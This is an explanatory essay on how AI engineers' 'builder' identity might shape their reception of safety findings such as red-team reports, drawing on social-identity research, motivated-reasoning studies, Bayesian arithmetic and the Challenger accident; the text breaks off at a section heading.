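# How builder identity among AI engineers affects their response to safety findings

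## What is a builder identity, and how could it affect judgement about safety?

Builder identity means seeing oneself as someone who makes working systems, and valuing the group of people who do the same. People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) often describe themselves this way, and some in the industry want to organise teams around the idea. The same people are often the first to see safety findings, meaning evidence that an AI system is or may become harmful, such as a test result, an incident alert, a research paper or a colleague's worry. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people treat members of their own group differently from outsiders. Whether this affects how an engineer reads a safety finding is a narrower question and is harder to study.

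Suppose an engineer plans to release a new AI model on Thursday, after five months of work. On Tuesday she receives a report from a red team, a group of testers who deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Using a certain kind of request, they got the model to produce instructions it should have withheld in eleven of forty tries. A fix would take two weeks. The testers work in another building, and none of them has ever released a product.

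To be receptive to the report, the engineer has to do three things. She has to notice it, which means opening it and seeing that it concerns her release. She has to believe it as far as it deserves, which may not be very far if, for example, the testers were working on last month's version. Then she has to act, by fixing the fault, delaying the release or telling someone who can. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, describe a similar division in moral psychology between ethical sensitivity, judgement and motivation. They add that researchers have mostly measured decision-making skill alone. In such tests, the engineer is given a dilemma that someone else has already identified, so a good score doesn't show whether she would have noticed the problem at work.

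What she does also depends on her company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work. Pay, competition with rival companies, a lack of authority to stop the release, or traits common among people who take such jobs could each lead her to release on Thursday without identity playing any part.

### Social identity and identification

Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out social identity theory, the standard account of how groups become part of a person's self-image, in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They assume that people want to think well of themselves. Since some of their self-image comes from groups, people also want to think well of their groups. They judge a group by comparing it with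 others, so they look for comparisons that favor the in-group, the people they count as "us", over some out-group.

Tajfel and Turner set three conditions for this. The person must see the membership as part of who they are; being labelled a member by others is not enough. The situation must invite comparison on something the group cares about, and the out-group must be one worth comparing with. An AI engineer who sees programming only as a way to pay the rent does not meet the first condition, whatever their job title.

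The theory grew out of experiments with deliberately trivial groups. Researchers divided participants at random but usually told them that the division reflected their performance on a minor task. Each participant then privately split money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each person's code number and group. Participants never met, the groups had no history, and nobody could award money to themselves. Participants still favoured their own group. They often accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other group, though many also tried to be fair. The favouritism persisted when the experimenters told participants that the division was random. Critics suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that not all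 of those had behaved as it predicted.

These experiments show how little it takes to make people feel part of a group. But the task was very different from judging a red-team report, because there is no correct way to split money between two strangers, while a reported fault in a model either exists or doesn't. In a somewhat closer experiment that Tajfel and Turner describe, Turner had 144 male undergraduates discuss a topic in groups of three and then rate their own group's work against another's, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group's work more than science students did. If this carries over to engineering, builders should be most defensive about findings on whether their system works, since that is what they pride themselves on. They might then resist a report that the model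 is broken more than a report about some distant social effect, which they could concede without loss of pride.

Ashforth and Mael (1989) applied the theory to the workplace in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization*. They define identification as a perception of oneness with a group, and argue that it grows where the group is distinctive and prestigious and where out-groups are easy to see. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have prestige and very visible rivals, so strong identification seems likely there. People who identify strongly tend to do what fits the identity, support institutions that embody it, and stereotype themselves and others.

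Engineers who identify strongly with a group could be more or less receptive to safety findings, depending on what the group admires. If it prizes careful testing, they should welcome a red-team report.

### What engineers mean by "builder"

The best-known study of how a technology company tries to shape its engineers' identity is Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (2006), first published in 1992. It is an ethnography, based on close observation of daily life in the engineering division of a large American corporation that Kunda calls "Tech". Management described the company as informal and non-authoritarian, and said it rewarded initiative and creativity. Kunda saw in this a form of what he calls normative control, in which the company tried to influence what its engineers believed and felt so that they would drive themselves. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Engineered Culture and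 Normative Control*, lists some of the means, including choreographed messages from leaders, trained culture experts and internal publications. The company used them to promote hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company.

The sociologist W. Richard Scott, in a comment that Kunda's publisher prints with the book, notes that employees at Tech often knew they were being manipulated and kept a mental distance from the official ideology. The pressure affected them anyway. This makes builder identity hard to measure with a questionnaire, since an engineer who mocks the company's slogans may still follow them at work.

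A group identity can also form with much less effort from management. For *Engineering Identity in a Japanese Factory*, Kilduff, Funk and Mehra (1997) spent 11 months with 11 engineers who developed, built and serviced machines for making semiconductors. Routines such as daily meetings, along with the physical layout of the site, sustained the engineers' sense of being a group as projects went through crises. A software team that meets every morning to discuss its upcoming releases has a similar routine.

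In the AI industry, "builder" has lately become almost a job title. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, predicted on a podcast that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of 2026. "It's just going to be replaced by 'builder,'" he said, according to Fortune (2026), and he expected this to be painful for many people. He reasons that everyone will write code once AI does most of the typing. In his view, as summarized in LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), humans will still direct AI agents, understand users and decide what to build. Pride then comes from the finished product rather than the code. Some of the developers in LeadDev's article object that the word strips engineering of its complexity.

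Jyothi Nookula, a product leader who previously worked at Meta and Amazon, applies the builder ideal to running a team. The abstract of a November 2026 conference talk, QCon San Francisco's *Builder-Driven Development* (2026), describes a team in which leaders set broad themes, builders choose where to focus, and their building time is protected from meetings. Nookula argues that the most useful information about AI agents comes from building the system and "seeing where it fails, often in ways nobody predicted", and rarely from planning documents. This view could make builders either more or less receptive to safety findings. They might welcome a red-team report because it lists failures they want to find. But they might also discount it because it is a document written by people who did not build the system, and it may well reach them through the kind of meeting the team tries to avoid.

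Other programmers hold an ideal that gives little weight to speed. In *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer*, the blogger purplesyringa (2026) says care, attention and precision define engineering, refuses to use AI for coding because it cannot guarantee correctness, and recalls a time when developers considered "move fast and break things" childish. An engineer like that would presumably take the two weeks. A podcast remark, a talk abstract and a blog post are not enough to estimate how many people hold each view, but they are reason not to assume that engineers who take pride in making things are impatient to release them.

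### Engineering students and the public

If engineers learn their values as part of learning the job, their values should change during their degrees. The sociologist Erin Cech looked for this change in *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), which followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. In their first and third years, the students rated from 1 to 5 how important various things were to a successful career. In their first and fourth years, they also rated how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need. The average of these four ratings is a "social consciousness" score. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech extended the work to 326 students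 and added a survey 18 months after graduation. Howland and colleagues repeated the social consciousness measure, with slightly different wording, at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019.

| What students rated | Study | First year | Third or fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | Cech, 245 students | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | Cech, 245 students | 4.39 | 3.94 |
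| Understanding how people use machines | Cech, 245 students | 4.28 | 3.55 |
| Social consciousness | Cech, 326 students | 2.94 | 2.74 |
| Social consciousness | Howland and colleagues, 278 students | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs engineers learn. The first is that cultural and political matters are not part of "real" engineering. The second is that technical skills are separate from social skills and more valuable. The third is that success reflects talent and effort, which makes other people's disadvantages look like their own doing. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a university summary of the later study, reports that concern for the public did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs.

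The decline is real in Cech's data, but its cause is less clear. She had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who might also have lost some idealism over the same years. The 2010 paper finds that social consciousness declined less among students who saw their programme as stressing ethics and policy, and Cech calls the link causal. Yet the statistical model behind this claim accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how far students' social consciousness changed. Cech told the engineers' society NSPE, in *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), that with a sample of this size the study "can't be the final word".

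Howland and colleagues later found no decline. Their students had volunteered and were in college during years of intense argument about race and politics in the United States, so this result does not disprove Cech's. In all three surveys, the students rated health and safety highest among seven considerations in engineering work and social considerations lowest. By their final year, more of them disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Rulifson and Bielefeldt, who also followed students over time, found that those who stayed in engineering came to agree that safety is a basic responsibility but became less concerned with helping disadvantaged people. Some also came to value loyalty to the company.

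An engineer can therefore score low on social consciousness and still refuse to release a faulty product. In AI, the difficulty may be deciding which findings count as safety issues. An engineer who sees instructions for making a weapon as a defect could see a chatbot that makes lonely users lonelier as someone else's responsibility.

### One engineer, several groups

An engineer at an AI company might think of several groups as "us", including the company itself. Product engineers turn models into things that customers use. Capability researchers try to make the next model able to do more, and safety researchers study how models go wrong and how to prevent it. Open-source developers publish code, and sometimes whole models, for anyone to use and change, and their closest peers may work for other firms. These groups overlap. For example, safety researchers are often builders too, because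 they need testing tools and have to write them.

The engineer with the Thursday release could therefore read the same report as coming from colleagues or from outsiders, depending on whether she is thinking as an employee or as a member of the product team. Similarity between groups doesn't guarantee goodwill, since on some measures in Turner's experiment, students favoured their own group more strongly when the other group resembled it. Looking back after 35 years in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now focus less on the organisation and more on the other things people identify with, because these "often matter even more". Researchers who survey AI staff only about loyalty to their employer could miss the identity that most affects their judgement about safety.

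Identity could interfere at any of the three steps, and the evidence differs for each. As an example of a failure to notice, Cech told NSPE about a laboratory that was developing facial recognition software to help autistic children read emotions. When visiting high-school students tried the software, several could not get it to work, and one of them correctly said that it didn't work on black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody there had thought to check. The builders' narrow range of experience explains this oversight at least as well as any pride in building. Of the three steps, laboratory psychology most directly addresses belief, with experiments on whether people dismiss criticism of their group more readily when it comes from outside.

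Whether engineers act on an ethical concern depends heavily on what they expect from colleagues. *Learning to prioritize the public good* surveyed a representative sample of practising American engineers. Those who had received training in public responsibilities in their engineering classes were more likely to report both noticing ethical issues at work and doing something about them, although people who care about such issues may also remember the training better. Nearly a third of respondents said they had never had any such training. In related interviews, most of the 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering were deeply concerned about the ethical and public consequences of AI, and a majority felt unprepared to handle such problems at work. When researchers put an ethical dilemma to 120 employed engineers, those without training in public responsibilities were more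 likely to think their colleagues might respect them less for reporting it.

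## How does group membership change the way people weigh criticism and evidence?

People reject criticism of their group more readily when it comes from an outsider than when it comes from a fellow member. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. It is the laboratory finding on groups that most closely matches the situation of the engineer who gets a red-team report from another building two days before her release. Her reaction would not necessarily be bias, because some sources deserve less trust.

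The participants in the experiments described below were mostly students, citizens of one country or supporters of a political party. None of the experiments recruited AI engineers, so applying the results to an AI company takes some guesswork.

### Criticism from outsiders

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which someone made negative or positive comments about Australia. Some readers learned the speaker was Australian, and others learned the speaker was foreign. Readers tolerated criticism surprisingly well from an Australian but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to criticism of university students. In a further experiment, the researchers traced the difference to how people saw the critics, with criticism from inside the group seeming more legitimate and more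 constructive.

Hornsey and Imani tested in 2004 whether Australians reject foreigners' criticism because foreigners may know little about Australia. They varied how much experience of the country the foreign critic had, and it made no difference. Foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met "just as much defensiveness" as those who had never been there, Hornsey said in University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). Readers' views of whether the critic meant to be constructive did explain their reactions. Experience mattered only for Australian critics, who could get a worse reception if they had too little of it.

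If engineers react the same way, a product team would have to believe that a tester wants the release to go well before it gave her reports a fair hearing. Sending her to sit with the team for a month wouldn't be enough.

Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, also varied the quality of the critic's argument. It affected how people responded to insiders but not to outsiders. The researchers call their conclusion "somewhat depressing", since it means people are likely to reject an outsider's message even when it is right and well argued. On this evidence, a red team that spends an extra week making its report more rigorous might not make it any more persuasive to engineers who see the team as outsiders.

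These studies relied on what people reported thinking about a comment. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, 2019) measured what people did in response to one. The participants, 118 students at the University of Wyoming, read a comment complaining that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity. About half thought a fellow student had written it, and the rest thought it came from a student at Colorado State University, a nearby rival. Each participant then had five minutes to write a reply and solve anagrams, with a countdown on the screen. Those who thought the commenter was a fellow student spent an average of 90 seconds on their reply and solved 5.2 anagrams. Those who thought the commenter was from Colorado State spent 129 seconds and solved 3.7, and about a fifth of them attacked the commenter, which hardly anyone in the other group did. Yet both groups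 agreed with the comment to about the same extent.

So the source of the comment affected how these students spent their time more than it affected what they believed. An engineer might likewise accept that a red-team report is broadly right and still spend a day writing a rebuttal instead of fixing the problem.

The effect weakened when students had something to lose. In another experiment, with 123 students, each solved anagram earned a ticket in a lottery for a $30 gift card. Students spent about as long replying to a rival as to a fellow student. They solved fewer anagrams after a rival's comment than after a fellow student's (4.0 versus 5.0), but this difference could be due to chance. In a closer analysis, it appeared only among students who identified at least moderately with the university. In two more experiments, the effect disappeared after students had a chance to praise their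 group for something else.

Students in the lottery earned more by ignoring the insult and getting on with their work. Money may have the opposite effect at an AI company. An engineer who owns shares in her company may gain from a quick release, so both money and pride could lead her to dismiss the report.

### Why bystanders object too

The intergroup sensitivity effect has replicated well. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) judged most of the classic studies too small, so they ran a large preregistered experiment and found the effect again. FORRT's replication database lists this experiment, in its entry *Beyond motivated reasoning*, as a successful replication of the pair's earlier work. In a conference abstract, Thürmer and McCrea describe ten smaller experiments and two large preregistered ones with 1,459 and 828 participants. In five of the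 smaller ones, people paid to punish outside critics. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) extends the finding to African American, European American and Latino students.

The usual explanation, that people reject outside criticism to protect their own self-image, is less well supported. If it were right, people with no stake in the group shouldn't mind outside criticism. But in the 2021 experiment, bystanders from a third group distinguished even more sharply between inside and outside critics than members of the criticised group did. Participants were also more sensitive to criticism of another group than of their own, which is hard to reconcile with social identity theory.

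Earlier studies had found signs of this. In *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found that British participants also preferred Australian critics of Australia to foreign ones, because of the motives they attributed to the critics. *Rules of engagement* (2020) reported three experiments on the public debate about refugees, in which people judged even members of their own group more harshly for criticising other groups.

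This looks like a social rule that people should criticise their own group and leave other groups to criticise themselves. An engineer who resents the red team might be applying that rule, and a colleague in finance with no builder identity could resent it just as much on her behalf. The report is received badly whether the cause is the rule or builder identity, but the remedy differs. If the cause is the rule, weakening the engineer's pride in building wouldn't help. The company would do better to make criticising product teams a normal and expected part of the red team's job.

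The subject of the criticism may matter as much as its source. Work by Rösler and two colleagues (2021) suggests that people are less defensive about criticism of their group's competence than of its morality, even when the critic is an outsider. A red team might therefore meet less defensiveness if it reports that a filter fails on eleven of forty requests than if it calls the product team irresponsible. By contrast, Turner's experiment with arts and science students suggested that builders would be most defensive about whether their system works.

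### Evidence that threatens a group's beliefs

Some psychologists think people judge evidence by whether its conclusion fits the beliefs of their group, which is called identity-protective reasoning. They think this happens even with numerical evidence, such as the counts and percentages in red-team reports. Numbers ought to leave less room for loyalty than a comment about the culture of Wyoming students, which is largely opinion.

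Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain this by incentives. An ordinary voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong but can lose a great deal by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. They add that very few facts become symbols of group loyalty; Americans, for example, do not split into camps over whether antibiotics work.

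Unlike that voter's opinion, an engineer's opinion of the model helps decide whether the company releases it, and she may have to deal with the consequences if she is wrong. A question about a filter's failure rate is also more like the one about antibiotics than the one about climate change. If builders do reason this way, they probably do so most often in arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, where an opinion can show which camp a person belongs to.

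Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. One version described a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who did not use it, so the cream seems to make rashes worse. Many people see that 223 is by far the largest number and conclude that the cream works, without comparing the proportions. Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as a study of whether crime rose or fell in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer sometimes pleased liberals and sometimes conservatives.

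Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. Those who scored well on a separate test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate participants, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers do the harder arithmetic when they dislike the easy wrong answer, but otherwise settle for it.

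If skill with numbers helps people reject evidence they don't like, that would be a problem in engineering, where most people have that skill. The best analysts at an AI company would also be the best at explaining away a bad test result.

Later experiments give little support to the theory's claim that numeracy widens the gap. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication in 2017, although *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, questioned whether they had repeated the original experiment. Persson and colleagues published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* in 2021, and later papers classify its result differently. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists it under mixed results, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) counts it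 among the studies that did not find the effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues ran the most convincing test. Kahan and Peters had argued that earlier replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. So Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the gap was about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, roughly the reverse of the original result.

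*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020) also reports a political gap that did not depend on numeracy. But the effect doesn't appear on every contested topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), which tested 1,114 people with data on topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, Democrats and Republicans did equally well.

Even where there is a gap, it might not come from loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out that people on opposite sides also start with different beliefs about the facts. Suppose a Democrat has read several careful studies showing that gun bans reduce crime, and she then sees a table that is easy to misread. If it seems at first glance to show that bans increase crime, she has good reason to suspect that she has misread it, so she looks again and finds the right answer. If it seems to show that bans reduce crime, it agrees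 with what she has read, so she moves on with a wrong answer that favours her party, even though loyalty played no part in the mistake.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by asking participants what they already believed about each topic. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the political gap only a little, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found more support for the objection. Among the 1,000 Americans they tested online, numeracy amplified the effect of a person's earlier opinion on the topic, but not the effect of their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues, who had a larger and more representative sample, also checked whether numeracy amplified the effect of earlier opinions and found that it did not. The two studies therefore conflict on whether people who are good with numbers rely more on what they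 already believe.

Yu and Opfer also replaced the table of numbers with shaded lines showing the same data. This raised accuracy by 75%, whether or not the data agreed with people's politics. Much of the error in these experiments therefore comes from trouble with fractions. A red team may persuade more engineers by plotting its results than by worrying about their loyalties.

### When it is reasonable to distrust a red team

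Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how often such evidence turns up when the claim is true, and how often it turns up when the claim is false.

Suppose that the engineer and her manager both think, before the report arrives, that there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. She believes that the red team reports a serious flaw in 80% of the models that have one, and in 20% of the models that are harmless. Out of 100 models like hers, she would expect the following:

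| | Red team reports a serious flaw | Red team reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models with a serious flaw | 8 | 2 |
| 90 harmless models | 18 | 72 |

Since her model got a bad report, it is one of the 26 in the first column. Eight of those have a serious flaw, so the chance that hers does is 8 in 26, or about 31%. In the usual notation:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

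The engineer's manager thinks the red team raises the alarm about almost everything, and he puts its false-alarm rate at 60%. By his estimate, the team would report 54 of the 90 harmless models, and a reported model would have an 8 in 62 chance, or about 13%, of having a serious flaw. If the company stops a launch whenever this chance reaches 25%, the engineer would stop the launch and her manager would go ahead with it.

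The manager and the engineer have both taken the red team's report into account and done the arithmetic correctly. They disagree only about the false-alarm rate, and anyone who puts it above about 27% should side with the manager. The company can check the rate, at least in principle, by calculating what share of harmless models the red team has reported in the past. If it is 60%, the manager is right to discount the report and the engineer is too trusting. The manager is biased only if the red team's record does not support his figure.

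Even then, he may have made an honest mistake. In the table, 18 of the 26 reports concern harmless models. A manager who had dealt with this red team for years would correctly remember that about 70% of its warnings were wrong. If he forgot the 72 harmless models that the team passed, he could easily mistake that figure for its false-alarm rate, which is 20%. The people who looked only at the largest number in Kahan's table made a similar error.

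Good records of a red team's reliability are hard to get. If engineers fix a flaw before release, nobody finds out how much harm it would have done. A flaw that does no harm in its first months may do some later. With few settled cases, everyone has to guess how reliable the red team is, and group loyalty can sway a guess much more easily than a count of correct findings.

A different colleague could trust the red team as much as the engineer does and still arrive at the manager's 13% if he started from a prior of 3.6% instead of 10%, perhaps because he wrote the filter and tested it himself. The objection of Tappin, Pennycook and Rand applies here too. The final estimate alone doesn't show whether a person distrusted the testers, was already confident in the model or was protecting the team. A company that wants to know has to ask for people's estimates before the report arrives.

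Distrust is a reason to discount the testers' word, but if they attach the forty requests they used, the engineer can run them herself. Once she has seen the model fail, it hardly matters whether she trusts the testers. A reader can likewise judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. That makes the result of Esposo and colleagues better evidence of bias than the original experiments with Australian and foreign critics. Someone who knows nothing else about two critics might reasonably prefer the local one, but it is hard to think of a good reason for ignoring how well the foreigner argues.

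### Teams that lose touch with outsiders

Engineers call the rejection of outside ideas "not invented here". Unlike the psychologists, Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied people who develop technology for a living. Their classic 1982 study compared how well 50 research and development teams in a large American corporation performed with how long each team's members had worked together. Performance rose over roughly the first year and a half and then held steady. It was noticeably lower in teams whose members had been together for five years or more.

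The long-standing teams also talked less with people elsewhere in the company and in the wider profession. Katz and Allen suggested that a stable team comes to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge of its field, and so stops taking outsiders' ideas seriously.

Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it. They measured communication and performance, but didn't test whether teams turned down outside ideas. A team that has stopped talking to outsiders may never hear of an idea, whereas Hornsey's Australians heard the criticism and disliked it. The study also compared different teams in a single company, so it can't show that time together caused the decline. Teams at AI companies may not keep the same members for five years, but a product team that protects its building time from meetings could lose touch with the red team much sooner.

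### When members criticise their own group

Since people are more receptive to criticism from insiders, a company might rely on its builders to raise problems, but this only works if the team does not turn against them for it. In 1988, José Marques and two colleagues described the black sheep effect, in which people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. They argued that a member's bad behaviour reflects on the whole group, so the others condemn it to protect the group's reputation.

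The black sheep effect is compatible with the intergroup sensitivity effect because the two concern different acts. The Australian critics in Hornsey's research made comments that readers took to be constructive, while the black sheep broke a rule that the group cared about. If an engineer asks for a two-week delay, her team could see her as a helpful insider if it admires careful testing, or as someone who broke a rule and embarrassed everyone if it prides itself on releasing on time.

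The black sheep effect, in which people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than a similar outsider, is in many textbooks, but the evidence for it has weakened. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, note that two well-known experiments from 1998 had only 66 and 37 participants, each divided among four groups. Samples this small tend to exaggerate an effect. Bonetto and colleagues ran six larger experiments in France and the United States, with a total of 1,132 participants. In some, Americans read about a fight started by either American or foreign basketball fans. In others, French participants judged someone who was homophobic or dogmatic. On average, participants in the six experiments judged members of their own group almost exactly as harshly as outsiders.

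These experiments used new scenarios instead of repeating the old ones, so they don't rule out the effect in every setting. Reading about a stranger at a basketball game is also very different from watching a colleague delay five months of one's own work. Still, this evidence gives little reason to expect builders to treat a dissenting builder worse than they would treat an outsider.

When an engineer finds a flaw, her colleagues may care about whom she tells. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found in *Keeping it in-house* that people disapprove more of a member's choice of audience when the member criticises the group in front of outsiders. If the engineer raises the flaw at the morning meeting and later repeats it to a journalist, her colleagues may react quite differently the second time.

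The psychologist Dominic Packer argued in 2008 that loyalty can make people speak up as well as keep them quiet. According to his normative conflict model, people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but they will challenge a norm if they come to think it harms the group, because they care what happens to the group. Members who identify weakly have less reason to make the effort, and may stay silent or leave.

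Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the model in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). Strongly identified members became more willing to dissent when they thought about how a norm might harm the group as a whole, but not when they thought about how it might harm individuals. Participants only reported their willingness to dissent, which is easier than objecting to a manager just before a launch.

If the model applies to AI companies, some of the more than a thousand employees who asked for the means to slow AI down may have been among the most committed builders. An engineer who loves her team has a strong reason to delay a release if she thinks a faulty system would damage the team or its reputation. But the model also suggests that her loyalty gives her no such reason if she expects the harm to fall on strangers and doubts that anyone would trace it back to the system.

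## What do accidents in other engineering fields show about engineers and warnings?

Aerospace investigators have left unusually full records of how engineers treat warnings at work. They collected internal memos and questioned the people who wrote them after NASA lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In all three cases, someone who knew the machine had seen part of the danger beforehand. These people were mostly engineers, which counts somewhat against the idea that pride in building makes people ignore warnings.

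### Challenger: nine years of evidence

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing.

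Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed Thiokol's contract, were the first to take it seriously. They asked for a redesign, and in January 1979 they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". As late as June 1984, Marshall told Thiokol that design changes were necessary, and Thiokol's engineers would not agree that any change was mandatory. This looks like the intergroup sensitivity effect, with the joint's designers discounting criticism from another organisation. But Thiokol's own calculations disagreed with Marshall's, and a redesign would have taken time and money.

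By 1985 the two sides had almost reversed their positions. In January a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Afterwards the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, who had been on the June 1984 call, saw that hot gas had got past a ring and blackened the grease behind it. That July he warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the company could lose a flight unless it set up a team to fix the joint. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, but when the Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

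The Thiokol engineers' evidence changed when they took apart used boosters and saw the damage. Loyalty to the company can't explain both their early complacency and their later alarm. Pride in their craft may even have contributed to that alarm. Ebeling told the Commission that to a hydraulics engineer like him, O-rings and seals were "very sacred", and that it had long bothered him to see the rocket industry expose them to such heat.

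Managers, meanwhile, kept approving flights because of a calculation. The O-rings were not designed to touch hot gas. When rings came back burnt, Thiokol calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 per cent. Then a ring from an April 1985 flight was found to have lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint" and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

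The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought the idea of a margin was confused. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, because the designers expected no crack, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. A filter that stops 29 of 40 harmful requests has also failed if its designers meant it to stop them all.

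### The night before the launch

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA staff at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. According to the Rogers Commission, Lund recommended against launching below 53°F. Boisjoly explained that cold made the rings harder and slower to seal, but he couldn't quantify the risk when asked. Someone else pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter.

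The engineers already had the data for a better argument. That night, people compared only the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. After the accident, the Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights with no damage found |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

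All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 15% of the warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights would be less than 1%. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis. A manager who remembers a red team's false alarms but forgets the models it passed makes a similar mistake. People can make this mistake without a motive, and the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had made it too.

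George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until each realised that nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, Thiokol's most senior executive in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and Thiokol went back on the line and recommended launching.

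Mason's remark became famous as an example of how a change of role can change a person's judgement, since Lund had the same charts before and after it. Lund gave the Commission a different explanation. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. All three explanations could be true at once, since thinking about customers is part of a manager's role. But a contractor afraid of losing business might have given in even if its vice president had kept thinking as an engineer.

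At the end of the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing after the call, and NASA staff told him it was not his concern. The engineers had noticed the danger and believed it was real, but they did not convince the managers who heard them, and the officials with the power to stop the launch never heard about the dispute. One of those officials, the launch director Gene Thomas, said he would have stopped it if he had known.

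### How danger becomes normal

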